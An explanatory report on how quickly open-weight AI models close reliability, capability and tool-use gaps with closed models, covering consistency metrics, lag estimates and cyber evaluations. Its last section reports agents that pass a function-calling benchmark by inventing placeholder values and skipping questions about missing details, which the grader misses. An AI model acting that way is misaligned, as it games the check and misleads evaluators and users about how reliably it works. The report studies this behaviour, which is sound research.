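# How quickly reliability gaps close after an open-weight AI model is released

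## What is a reliability gap, and when has it closed?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what a language model writes in response to an input. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, as are many of Alibaba's Qwen models. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is available only through its developer's service or hosts the developer approves.

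People who hold the weights can also change them, usually by fine-tuning. This is further training on a comparatively small dataset, which shifts some of the model's behaviour and leaves most of what it learned in place. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observed that gains in AI capability increasingly come from work done after the initial training, including refinement for specific tasks. Outsiders can do much of that work once the weights are public, so one might expect them to repair a new model's weaknesses quickly. Three kinds of weakness can be used to test this: mistakes in calling outside software tools, hallucination (stating false things as fact), and poor resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse.

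A reliability gap is the difference between an open-weight model's score and the best closed model's score on some measure of reliable behaviour. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a model behaves correctly, whereas capability is the hardest task it can sometimes do. A model that correctly rebooks a complicated flight once in five attempts has the capability, but an airline would be unwise to let customers use it. Researchers have found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in capability by months, but an open-weight model can catch up in capability and still be less reliable.

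### Four dimensions of reliability

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. That definition is hard to apply to an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in steps and uses software tools along the way. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that nobody has a settled notion of failure for agents (a right answer may come by an unsafe path), or a fixed list of the demands an agent will meet. They looked instead for concerns that recur across aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other safety-critical industries, and settled on four:

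- Consistency: whether the system behaves the same way when someone runs it again under the same conditions.
- Robustness: whether performance holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words the request differently.
- Predictability: whether the system's stated confidence is a good guide to when it will fail.
- Safety, in a narrow sense: how often the system breaks rules set for the task, and how bad the consequences are. Deliberate attacks are outside their scope, so resistance to jailbreaks needs measures of its own.

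The twelve metrics under these headings are designed so that higher accuracy does not automatically raise them. One of them, outcome consistency, gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of runs in which the agent succeeds, and then averages the scores over all tasks. Two agents that are both right 60% of the time can therefore score very differently. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the others scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task scores 0.04. The first agent is far easier to deploy, because a company can find out which tasks not to give it.

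An agent that always fails a task also scores 1 for consistency, though, so the score is of little use without a measure of accuracy. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, reports both how often repeated runs agree on a verdict and what share of the agreed verdicts are wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team kept only the 26 airline tasks with a correct answer key, because an audit had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times, with random sampling switched off where the provider allowed it. The team then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability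 of 20%, altered data formats, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. A separate language model checked the transcripts for broken rules.

Over that period of just over two years, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Newer models stated confidence levels closer to their true success rates and broke fewer rules. Most models handled failing tools well, but several lost accuracy when the same request was worded differently. Outcome consistency stayed low, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

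Every model in the study is closed, so the results show how reliable open-weight models would need to become, but not how far behind they are. If the reliability of closed models improves slowly, catching up in reliability should be easier than catching up in capability, other things being equal. The authors suspect that progress was uneven because developers deliberately trained for calibration and rule-following, though they cannot confirm this from outside. If they are right, these qualities respond to training, and outside fine-tuners may improve them more easily than consistency. The evidence for all of this is narrow because it comes from two benchmarks, each run with one software framework.

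In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway, but only near perfect accuracy. For high-stakes autonomous work, they think unpredictable errors stop mattering at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so they don't believe the straight line through their data, which would reach perfect reliability in about three years. Their expectation is a guess, but it affects how one should measure a gap.

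### Why small gaps grow over repeated trials

An agent that handles one kind of request all day has to succeed repeatedly. If each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that k trials all succeed is p^k.

| Success per trial | All 8 trials succeed | All 20 trials succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 12% |
| 95% | 66% | 36% |
| 99% | 92% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

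Two models at 90% and 95% look close on a leaderboard. Over eight trials they are 23 percentage points apart.

In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a metric called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. It is stricter than pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats success on a single run as a measure of capability and success on every run as the measure of reliability.

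The table assumes that trials are independent and identically distributed, but real tasks differ in difficulty. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits statistical models to records of agents at work, lists this assumption among the conditions for interpreting pass^k. Differences in difficulty make the true chance of repeated success higher than the table shows. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. Its average is 90%, but its chance of eight successes on a randomly chosen task is 58%, compared with 43% in the table. Older results in *τ-bench* show a larger effect. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks. Eight independent attempts at that rate would all succeed about 2% of the time, but the measured figure was about 25%. The table's 43% and 66% are therefore best read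 as minimums for agents with those averages, provided that attempts at any one task are independent of each other.

Even with that correction, requiring repeated success can widen a gap a great deal. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, and checked whether the company's records ended up in the right state. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of single attempts and the open-weight Kimi-K3 on 57.37%, a gap of 9 points. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on all 20 attempts for 47.53% of tasks and Kimi-K3 for 17.60%, a gap of 30 points. The usual single-attempt score would therefore make Kimi-K3 seem a much closer substitute than it was.

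### Measuring how much of a gap has closed

The natural measure of progress is the share of the original gap that fine-tuning has removed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{fine-tuned score} - \text{score at release}}{\text{closed score} - \text{score at release}}$$

In a toy example with invented numbers, an open-weight model scores 60 on the day of its release, when the best closed model scores 90. Six months later, someone has fine-tuned it to score 81. The tuning recovered 21 of the original 30 points, so 70% of the gap has closed. If the best closed score has meanwhile risen to 95, the gap from the original 60 is 35 points, and the same 21 points are 60% of it.

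The score of 90 is a fixed target: the best score of any closed model on the day of the open release. It is the right target for measuring how fast people repair the faults a model came with. The score of 95 is the best closed score today, a moving target that matters to someone choosing a model this week. The closing time is the time from the open release until a version of the model first reaches the chosen target. A model may reach the fixed target quickly but never reach the moving one.

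The formula also works for measures where lower is better, such as hallucination rate, because both differences change sign. It is unreliable when the original gap is small, because a point or two of noise can then change the share greatly. Noise also makes it harder to tell when a gap has closed. In the business-task study, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 scored 66.50% and 65.36%, with standard errors of nearly two points each, so we couldn't confidently say that a fine-tuned model scoring 65% was behind. Any claim about when a gap closed therefore needs a tolerance, chosen before looking at the results.

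How much of a reliability gap has closed depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's success rate from 90% to 95% per trial, and a closed model succeeds 99% of the time. Measured on single trials, 56% of the gap has closed. Measured on the chance of passing eight independent trials in a row, 47% has. If Rabanser and his co-authors are right that each tenfold cut in errors is equally hard, the fair scale is logarithmic. Errors have halved, and matching the closed model takes a tenfold cut, so on that scale only 30% of the gap has closed. None of the three figures is wrong, but only the first supports a claim that "most of the gap" has closed, so the number of months that takes also depends on the scale.

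In the study of business tasks, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Its single-attempt score rose from 51.70% to 60.78%, which closed 61% of the gap to Claude Opus 5, the best closed model they tested. The training used the same simulated environment that produced the scores, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. The gain also covers only single attempts. Before this training, the gap was far wider for 20 successes in a row, where Qwen scored 10.93% and Claude Opus 5 scored 47.53%.

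Before tuning, the model had solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts. Fine-tuning could raise the score by making occasional successes routine. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the gap between 51.70% and 89.35% as a good reason to try fine-tuning, but says the gap neither predicts nor limits the result. In this case, tuning closed about a quarter of that gap.

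### Three routes to a smaller gap

A better score some months after an open release can come from three different places.

The first is a community fine-tune, which is a version of the same weights fine-tuned by anyone other than the original developer. This includes companies and universities, so the tuned Qwen model above is a community fine-tune.

The second is a successor release, the next model version from the original developer. It may have new training data, a new design and a much larger budget, and outsiders' work on the old weights usually contributes little to it.

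The third is better serving. Serving means running a model for users, including the software, the prompt template (the fixed layout that wraps each message) and the numerical precision. A faulty template can break tool use even when the model itself is sound. Serving can also affect consistency, and Rabanser and colleagues cite it in explaining why answers vary even with random sampling switched off. Computer arithmetic rounds, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling, and a tiny difference is sometimes enough to change which word the model picks.

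Mixing up the routes by which a gap closes gives a wrong estimate of how fast each one works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model comes out in January with a score of 60, against 90 for a closed model. In March the hosts fix a broken template and the score rises to 66. In June a community fine-tune reaches 72, and in August the developer releases a successor that scores 84. The model family's best score has risen 24 points in seven months, closing 80% of the initial gap, but fine-tuning contributed only 6 of those points. Someone who plots only the best scores could therefore conclude that fine-tuning works faster than it does. The broken template also made the initial gap look too wide. Under proper serving it was 24 points, and fine-tuning closed a quarter of it.

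The distinction matters in practice because the January weights do not improve when the August model appears. A hospital that built its system on the January model keeps that model's faults until it tunes or replaces the model. Anyone forecasting how quickly gaps will close after the next open release also needs to know who closed earlier gaps, since a developer's plans and a volunteer community's interest can change independently.

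Real cases are rarely this clear. Li and colleagues also tuned Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026, and it scored 53.17%. Its August successor, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 51.70% without outside tuning. The difference is within the margins of error. Their leaderboard has no entry for Qwen3.6-27B before tuning, so readers can't tell from it how much of the 53.17% came from the tuning.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) offers a rule that would prevent much of this confusion. A reliability claim holds for one exact configuration, and whenever the model, prompt, tools or workflow change, somebody has to record the change and retest the affected parts. For a fine-tune, this means rescoring the original weights under the same serving conditions as the fine-tune and comparing against that score, rather than any score the developer published on release day.

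### Gaps that are still open

Gaps that have not closed yet are easy to mishandle. If a model came out ten months ago and still trails its target, we know only that its closing time exceeds ten months. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The same problem arises in medical trials when some patients are still alive at the end of the study.

In a hypothetical group of five open-weight models, three closed their gaps after 3, 5 and 8 months, and two are still behind after 10 and 14 months. Averaging the three closing times gives a little over 5 months, which is too low because it leaves out the slowest models. Counting 10 and 14 as closing times raises the average to 8 months, which is still too low because those two gaps have yet to close. The mean cannot be known until both close, which may never happen. The median is safer because three of the five gaps had closed by month 8,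 so it is 8 months regardless of when or whether the other two gaps close.

Infrequent testing makes closing dates even less certain. If a gap is open at one evaluation in March and closed at the next in September, it closed sometime in between, and using the September date overstates how long it took.

Fine-tuners have little reason to keep working on an old model once a better one is free to download. If they move on, the old model's reliability gap may never close. Standard methods for censored data assume that gaps no longer observed would have gone on closing like the rest, so applying them here would make fine-tuning look faster than it is.

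## How far behind are open-weight models in general capability?

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed models' scores. Most estimates for general capability are three to six months, though some narrower or private tests show longer lags, of up to ten months. These lags are a natural baseline for judging whether reliability gaps close quickly.

### How a capability lag is computed

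The most widely used figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a statistical model to combine results from many benchmarks into a single score. A capability lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach the same score. On a graph of scores against dates, the lag is the horizontal distance between the closed and open lines, while the vertical distance is the gap in points on a given day.

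Five models from Epoch's May 2026 data illustrate the difference:

| Release date | Model | Type | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | closed | 150.00 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 153.45 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | closed | 157.73 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | open-weight | 151.60 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | closed | 159.35 |

At release, Kimi K2.6 was 6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. It lagged closed models by about five months, counting from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model in the table to pass Kimi K2.6's score. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, GPT-5.5 Pro widened the gap to almost 8 points, but the lag grew by only three days.

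The scores are uncertain, however. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.4 Pro's score. To allow for this, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It tested significance by repeatedly resampling the benchmark results and recalculating every score. If the open-weight model scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch counted it as having plausibly caught up.

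The average lag by this method was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The 5% rule favors open-weight models, since a model can pass it while probably still being worse. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so "four months behind" may understate how far behind open-weight models are.

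In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months, or 7 points, since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The newer estimate lies within that interval, and Epoch changed its method in between, from averaging over score levels to averaging over days, so the two estimates don't show that open-weight models are falling further behind. The lag also varies a lot. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas in 2024 Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

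### Newer estimates, including Kimi K3 and its successor

Epoch's May average predates Kimi K3. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a gap of 5 ECI points on 1 September, smaller than the spring average. Two months later, the closed model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best score in late October had been 169, so this one release raised the top score by as much as the entire September gap.

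Mozilla also estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The closed models' horizon was doubling every 5.5 months in this analysis, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures, based on a progress index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, it counts the days between the public release of the first closed model to match its score and the publication of its weights. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

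By 3 December the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown from 64 to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model appearing. A model's lag is therefore shortest on its release day. Epoch's average includes the waiting time between releases, which is one reason it is longer than Raschka's figures for the Kimi models.

The timing of Raschka's article lets us check an earlier extrapolation. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extrapolated the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted this date because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months, and that average turned out to be the better guide. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging every generation of models by one set of benchmarks, since each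 benchmark is a product of its time. Once closed models score near the top of an old benchmark, they have little room to improve on it, so open-weight models can catch up there while falling behind on harder work.

### Lags in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the narrow field in which researchers have measured the lag most often. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) uses a version of the ECI built from security tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind this result. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, which is between the score of GPT-5.4 from March (157) and those of two closed models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). By October the best closed score was 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

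The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a somewhat shorter lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its researchers gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as reverse engineering and breaking into websites. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from 18 that a technically trained novice could usually solve to 8 that call for more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at every level as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

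AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far on this range as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models in cybersecurity.

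AISI's overall estimate of the lag is four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because there are few of them, and because a model may stall on one if it lacks either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI also warns that the estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

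In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker likes. The strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

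Kimi K3 completed the whole range once in ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models completed it six and seven times. Kimi K3 has therefore caught up with them in capability on this test, but not in reliability.

Open-weight models are not always further behind in cybersecurity than in general capability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall capability, but similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cybersecurity. That puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind in general capability and four months behind in cybersecurity, the reverse of the pattern in Epoch's figures. The size of the gap seems to depend at least as much on the choice of tests as on the field.

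### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different end dates. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 counts back from mid-October, when Barry published it. Z.ai had announced the model in mid-August, only about four months after the first closed models to outscore it. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), only selected security partners had access to GLM-5.3 at first, so the lag is longer if it is measured to the date when anyone could download the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, put the time from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the arrival of a comparable open-weight model at about five months. They work for Anthropic, which made Mythos Preview and has a commercial interest in the comparison, but their figure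 fits Epoch's scores.

A researcher tracking the lag over time also has to choose a date for each measurement. OpenAI's o1-preview came out in September 2024, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 matched it on several benchmarks 4.3 months later. That lag can be recorded under September, when the gap opened, or January, when it closed. Using the closed model's release date makes the current lag look too short, because the slowest recent gaps are still open and their full length is unknown (they are "censored"). Using the open model's release date avoids this problem, but it measures gaps that have just closed, and today's gaps may last longer.

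Estimates of the lag differ most between public and private tests. Developers can train on questions similar to those in a public benchmark, and sometimes the questions themselves end up in the training data. A 2026 analysis of nine public and eight private benchmarks measured how many months passed between the first closed model reaching a given score and the first open-weight model reaching it. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The lag had been growing since January 2025 on both kinds of test, whereas AISI found it shrinking in cybersecurity.

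The secrecy of the questions may not explain the whole difference. The lag was longest on the three reasoning benchmarks, all of which were private, so the subject could be part of the cause. Evaluators who want to protect their questions also tend to run open-weight models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host can lower the score. Even so, Epoch AI accepts that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and lists this as a reason its own estimate may be too low.

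Another reason is that companies don't release everything they build. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and Epoch's general index includes only models with enough public benchmark results. If a company uses a stronger model internally for months, the true lag is longer than either method can measure. But including restricted models doesn't always change the estimated lag much. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, but leaving it out would barely change the cybersecurity lag, because GPT-5.5 also outscored GLM-5.3 and came out in the same month.

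Distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs, may explain some of the catching up. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven. If distillation is common, the lag depends partly on when outsiders get access to a closed model's outputs, and a restricted release could lengthen it. A distilled model might also do better on familiar kinds of question than on unfamiliar ones, which would widen the gap between public and private test scores.

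Four to six months is a reasonable baseline lag for reliability scores on public tests. Eight to ten months is a better baseline for private tests, although that figure is based on a single analysis.

### Lags compare one new model with another

None of these figures measures whether a model improves after its release. Epoch's data include a few community fine-tunes, such as a version of Llama 3 by the company Nous Research, but the models that set the recent lags are all developers' own releases. The lag might therefore stay the same even if community fine-tuning stopped.

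Z.ai's GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on benchmarks for exploiting software flaws, about two months after the older model came out. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, both were built on the same base model, the version that comes out of the initial training, and every gain came from post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a finished product. GLM-5.3 counts as a successor release in the lag figures, but its gains suggest that a recently released model can have a lot of room for improvement, at least for a developer with Z.ai's data, computing power and knowledge of how it trained the model.

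## How quickly does tool-use accuracy catch up?

Tool use is the clearest case of outsiders quickly repairing an open-weight model. In 2024, a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3 matched the best closed models on the standard test three months after Meta released the weights. The gap reopened on longer, more realistic tasks, but fine-tunes had closed it again by April 2025. However, a September 2026 study found that the top-scoring fine-tune rarely asked for missing information and usually guessed instead, which the test did not penalize.

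### How the Berkeley leaderboard scores a tool call

A language model produces text, so it needs outside software to look up the weather or book a flight. The developer gives the model a list of functions and the arguments each one takes. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request such as get_weather("Palo Alto", "today"). Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result to the model. Small errors in the call can make it fail. *xLAM* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) describes calls to functions that weren't on the list, and calls that send text formatted like a list where the function needs an actual list.

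The usual test of tool-use accuracy is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Software checks most simple calls without running them, by parsing each one into a syntax tree (a map of its structure) and comparing the function and arguments with a reference answer (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). This makes it practical to test thousands of functions. Other questions offer only irrelevant tools, and the model is correct if it calls none of them.

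The first version of the leaderboard covered single requests, some of which needed several calls at once. The second added functions and prompts from real users. The third, from late 2024, added multi-turn conversations in which the model works on a simulated system, such as a brokerage account or a car's controls. The grader checks the state of the system after each turn, because there may be several correct ways to reach it. There are 200 conversations in each of four categories: ordinary ones, ones with a lot of extra text, ones in which the user leaves out a necessary detail, and ones in which a necessary function is missing at first.

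The fourth version added web search and memory. These now make up 40% of the overall score, and multi-turn conversations make up another 30%, according to the documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit. A 90% score from 2024 therefore isn't comparable to an overall score from 2026.

### Three months to the top, then a harder test

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024. By mid-July the chip company Groq and its partner Glaive had fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version to 90.76% on the leaderboard and the 8-billion-parameter version to 89.06%. In *Introducing Llama-3-Groq-Tool-Use Models*, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then less than a month old, had 90.18%. Groq ran the public test code itself, and the larger model's lead of 0.58 points is too small to mean much. But even a tie is impressive, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Llama 3.

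Groq checked its training data for overlap with the test questions, found rates of 5.6% and 1.3% in the two datasets it used, and concluded that there was little or no overfitting. A check like this can catch copied questions, but not training examples that resemble the test in style and format. Groq also advised customers to use the new models only for queries that need tools, and to send everything else to a general model such as the original Llama 3. Tool-use accuracy improved quickly partly because the new models were built for that narrow purpose.

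In September 2024 the software company Salesforce took first place on the second version of the leaderboard with a fine-tune from its first xLAM series. While preparing the training data, Zhang and colleagues noticed that tool calls in public training sets often contained values that appeared nowhere in the conversation. Language models had generated much of this data and made up the values. The team used other language models to find such examples, so at least some fine-tuners knew early on that their data could teach a model to guess values.

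Multi-turn conversations exposed how little the single-turn scores had covered. These are some of the results on 3 April 2025, as reported by Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *APIGen-MT*:

| Model | Type | Single-turn calls (%) | Multi-turn tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolACE-8B | community fine-tune | 87.54 | 7.75 |
| o1 | closed | 85.67 | 36.00 |
| ToolACE-2-8B | community fine-tune | 87.58 | 36.88 |
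| GPT-4o | closed | 88.10 | 47.62 |
| watt-tool-70b | community fine-tune | 84.06 | 58.75 |
| xLAM-2-70b | community fine-tune | 88.48 | 75.12 |

All six models score within five points of each other on single-turn calls, but they are up to 67 points apart on multi-turn tasks. ToolACE-8B, which *GenesisFunc* (2026) calls the previous state of the art among open models, failed more than nine in ten of the multi-turn tasks.

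Salesforce's xLAM-2-70b, a fine-tune of Llama 3.1, scored more than twice as high as o1 and beat GPT-4o, the best closed model in the table, by 27.5 points. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, so outside developers needed at most nine months to make it outperform the closed models on these tasks. Someone may have closed the gap earlier, because the leaderboard only shows the standings on one day, and watt-tool-70b was also ahead of GPT-4o by then.

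### How Salesforce trained xLAM-2

Good examples of long conversations with tools are scarce, so Prabhakar and colleagues generated them. They separated the problem of deciding what should happen in a conversation from the problem of writing it:

1. A language model receives a sample of functions, business rules, customer records and a customer persona. It writes a blueprint, which consists of the customer's request, the correct tool calls and the information that the customer should receive.
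2. Software checks that the calls have the right format and runs them in a simulated environment. Small test programs check them against the business rules.
3. A panel of language models votes on whether the calls do what the customer wanted. Rejected blueprints go back to the first model with an explanation. This feedback raised the share of usable blueprints from 28% to 70%.
4. To make harder tasks, the pipeline joins several approved blueprints and writes a single request that covers all of them. It checks the rules again, since two tasks that are fine separately may conflict, such as returning an order and cancelling it.
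5. One language model plays the customer and reveals the details gradually, while GPT-4o plays the agent. The pipeline keeps a conversation only if the final state of the database and the agent's answers match the blueprint.
6. The team fine-tunes a Llama or Qwen model to imitate the agent's side of these conversations, along with other tool-use data.

The filter in step 5 allows the student to overtake its teacher. GPT-4o fails many of the tasks, but xLAM-2 learns only from the successes. The method also relies on a strong model's outputs, much of which came from a closed model here, so part of the speed of community repair in this case came from distillation.

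### How much of the gap did it close?

The team generated its conversations for τ-bench, the customer-service test whose pass^k metric came up earlier. Llama 3.1 70B solved 38.2% of tasks on average across the retail and airline sections, and xLAM-2-70b solved 56.2%. The share of the gap that this closes depends on the closed model one chooses:

| Closed model | Score (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
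| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | 49.3 | 162% |
| o1 | 63.9 | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an optimised prompt | 69.8 | 57% |

The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the fixed target because it was the best of the listed models available when Llama 3.1 came out. The fine-tune passed it comfortably, and made up somewhat more than half of the gap to the best closed-model score by April 2025. These shares are approximate because several of the closed-model scores come from the developers' own tests, and Salesforce didn't optimise its own prompts.

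There is some evidence that consistency improved too. On the airline tasks, xLAM-2-70b was slightly less likely than Claude to succeed on a single attempt, but more likely to succeed on all five attempts.

However, the training environment was very close to the test. The pipeline's 28 functions and business rules came from τ-bench, and only the tasks were new. The 18-point gain is therefore a poor guide to how the model would handle tools it had never seen. This is less of a problem for a company that wants to deploy an agent, because it knows its own tools and rules and can train on them in the same way.

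Results on less familiar tools are mixed. In Wizwand's collection of results, *Tool Use on BFCL Agentic v4 (out-of-distribution)*, xLAM-2-70b scored 13 on the web search tasks introduced in the fourth version of the Berkeley leaderboard, while Qwen3-14B, a newer general-purpose model a fifth of its size, scored 34. The 32-billion-parameter xLAM-2 scored 31, so the weakness isn't uniform across the family. In *FinToolSyn* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on financial tools raised its score on the Berkeley leaderboard by only 3.9 points and left its τ-bench score unchanged. The best evidence of transfer comes from *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), in which training in a simulated company raised a model's score from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a separate test that covers 32 software applications.

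Some fine-tuners don't try to keep training and test data separate. *GenesisFunc* took its training tools directly from the Berkeley leaderboard and openly treated the leaderboard as an in-domain test. Its 8-billion-parameter model beat ToolACE-8B by only 2.5% to 3.8% in relative terms, which suggests that single-turn calls had little room left to improve.

### Passing the test without asking

An agent that lacks a customer's account number should ask for it. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this. It sorted each response into one of four actions and compared it with the action the situation required: calling a tool, asking for information, refusing when the available tools can't fulfill the request, or confirming something with the user. In the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, the right action is to ask when a detail is missing,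 to refuse when a function is missing, and otherwise to call a tool.

The main measure is gold action recall, the share of conversations in which the model takes the required type of action at least once. If a model could pass only by taking that type of action, its accuracy could never exceed its recall. When accuracy is higher, the model must have passed some conversations without taking the required type of action.

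One of their examples shows how this happens. A user's request leaves out a required detail. The agent should ask for it, but instead it calls the tool with an invented placeholder, "my_token". The benchmark's next user message supplies the missing detail regardless of what the agent did. The agent then calls the tool again with the real value, and the system ends up in the right state. The grader skips turns for which the reference solution has no tool call, including the turn with the invented value, so the agent passes.

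The results for some of the models are below. "Asked" and "refused" are gold action recall, and "passed" is ordinary accuracy on the same 200 conversations.

| Model | All tasks: passed (%) | Missing detail: asked (%) | Missing detail: passed (%) | Missing function: refused (%) | Missing function: passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3 | 53.0 | 2.5 | 41.0 | 1.5 |
| xLAM-2-8b | 71.8 | 19.5 | 65.5 | 10.0 | 73.5 |
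| xLAM-2-70b | 77.5 | 8.5 | 74.5 | 17.0 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.4 | 84.0 | 36.0 | 40.0 | 41.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 63.1 | 84.0 | 55.5 | 49.5 | 63.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 69.4 | 85.5 | 62.5 | 37.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.6 | 44.0 | 41.5 | 65.5 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 66.5 | 45.5 |

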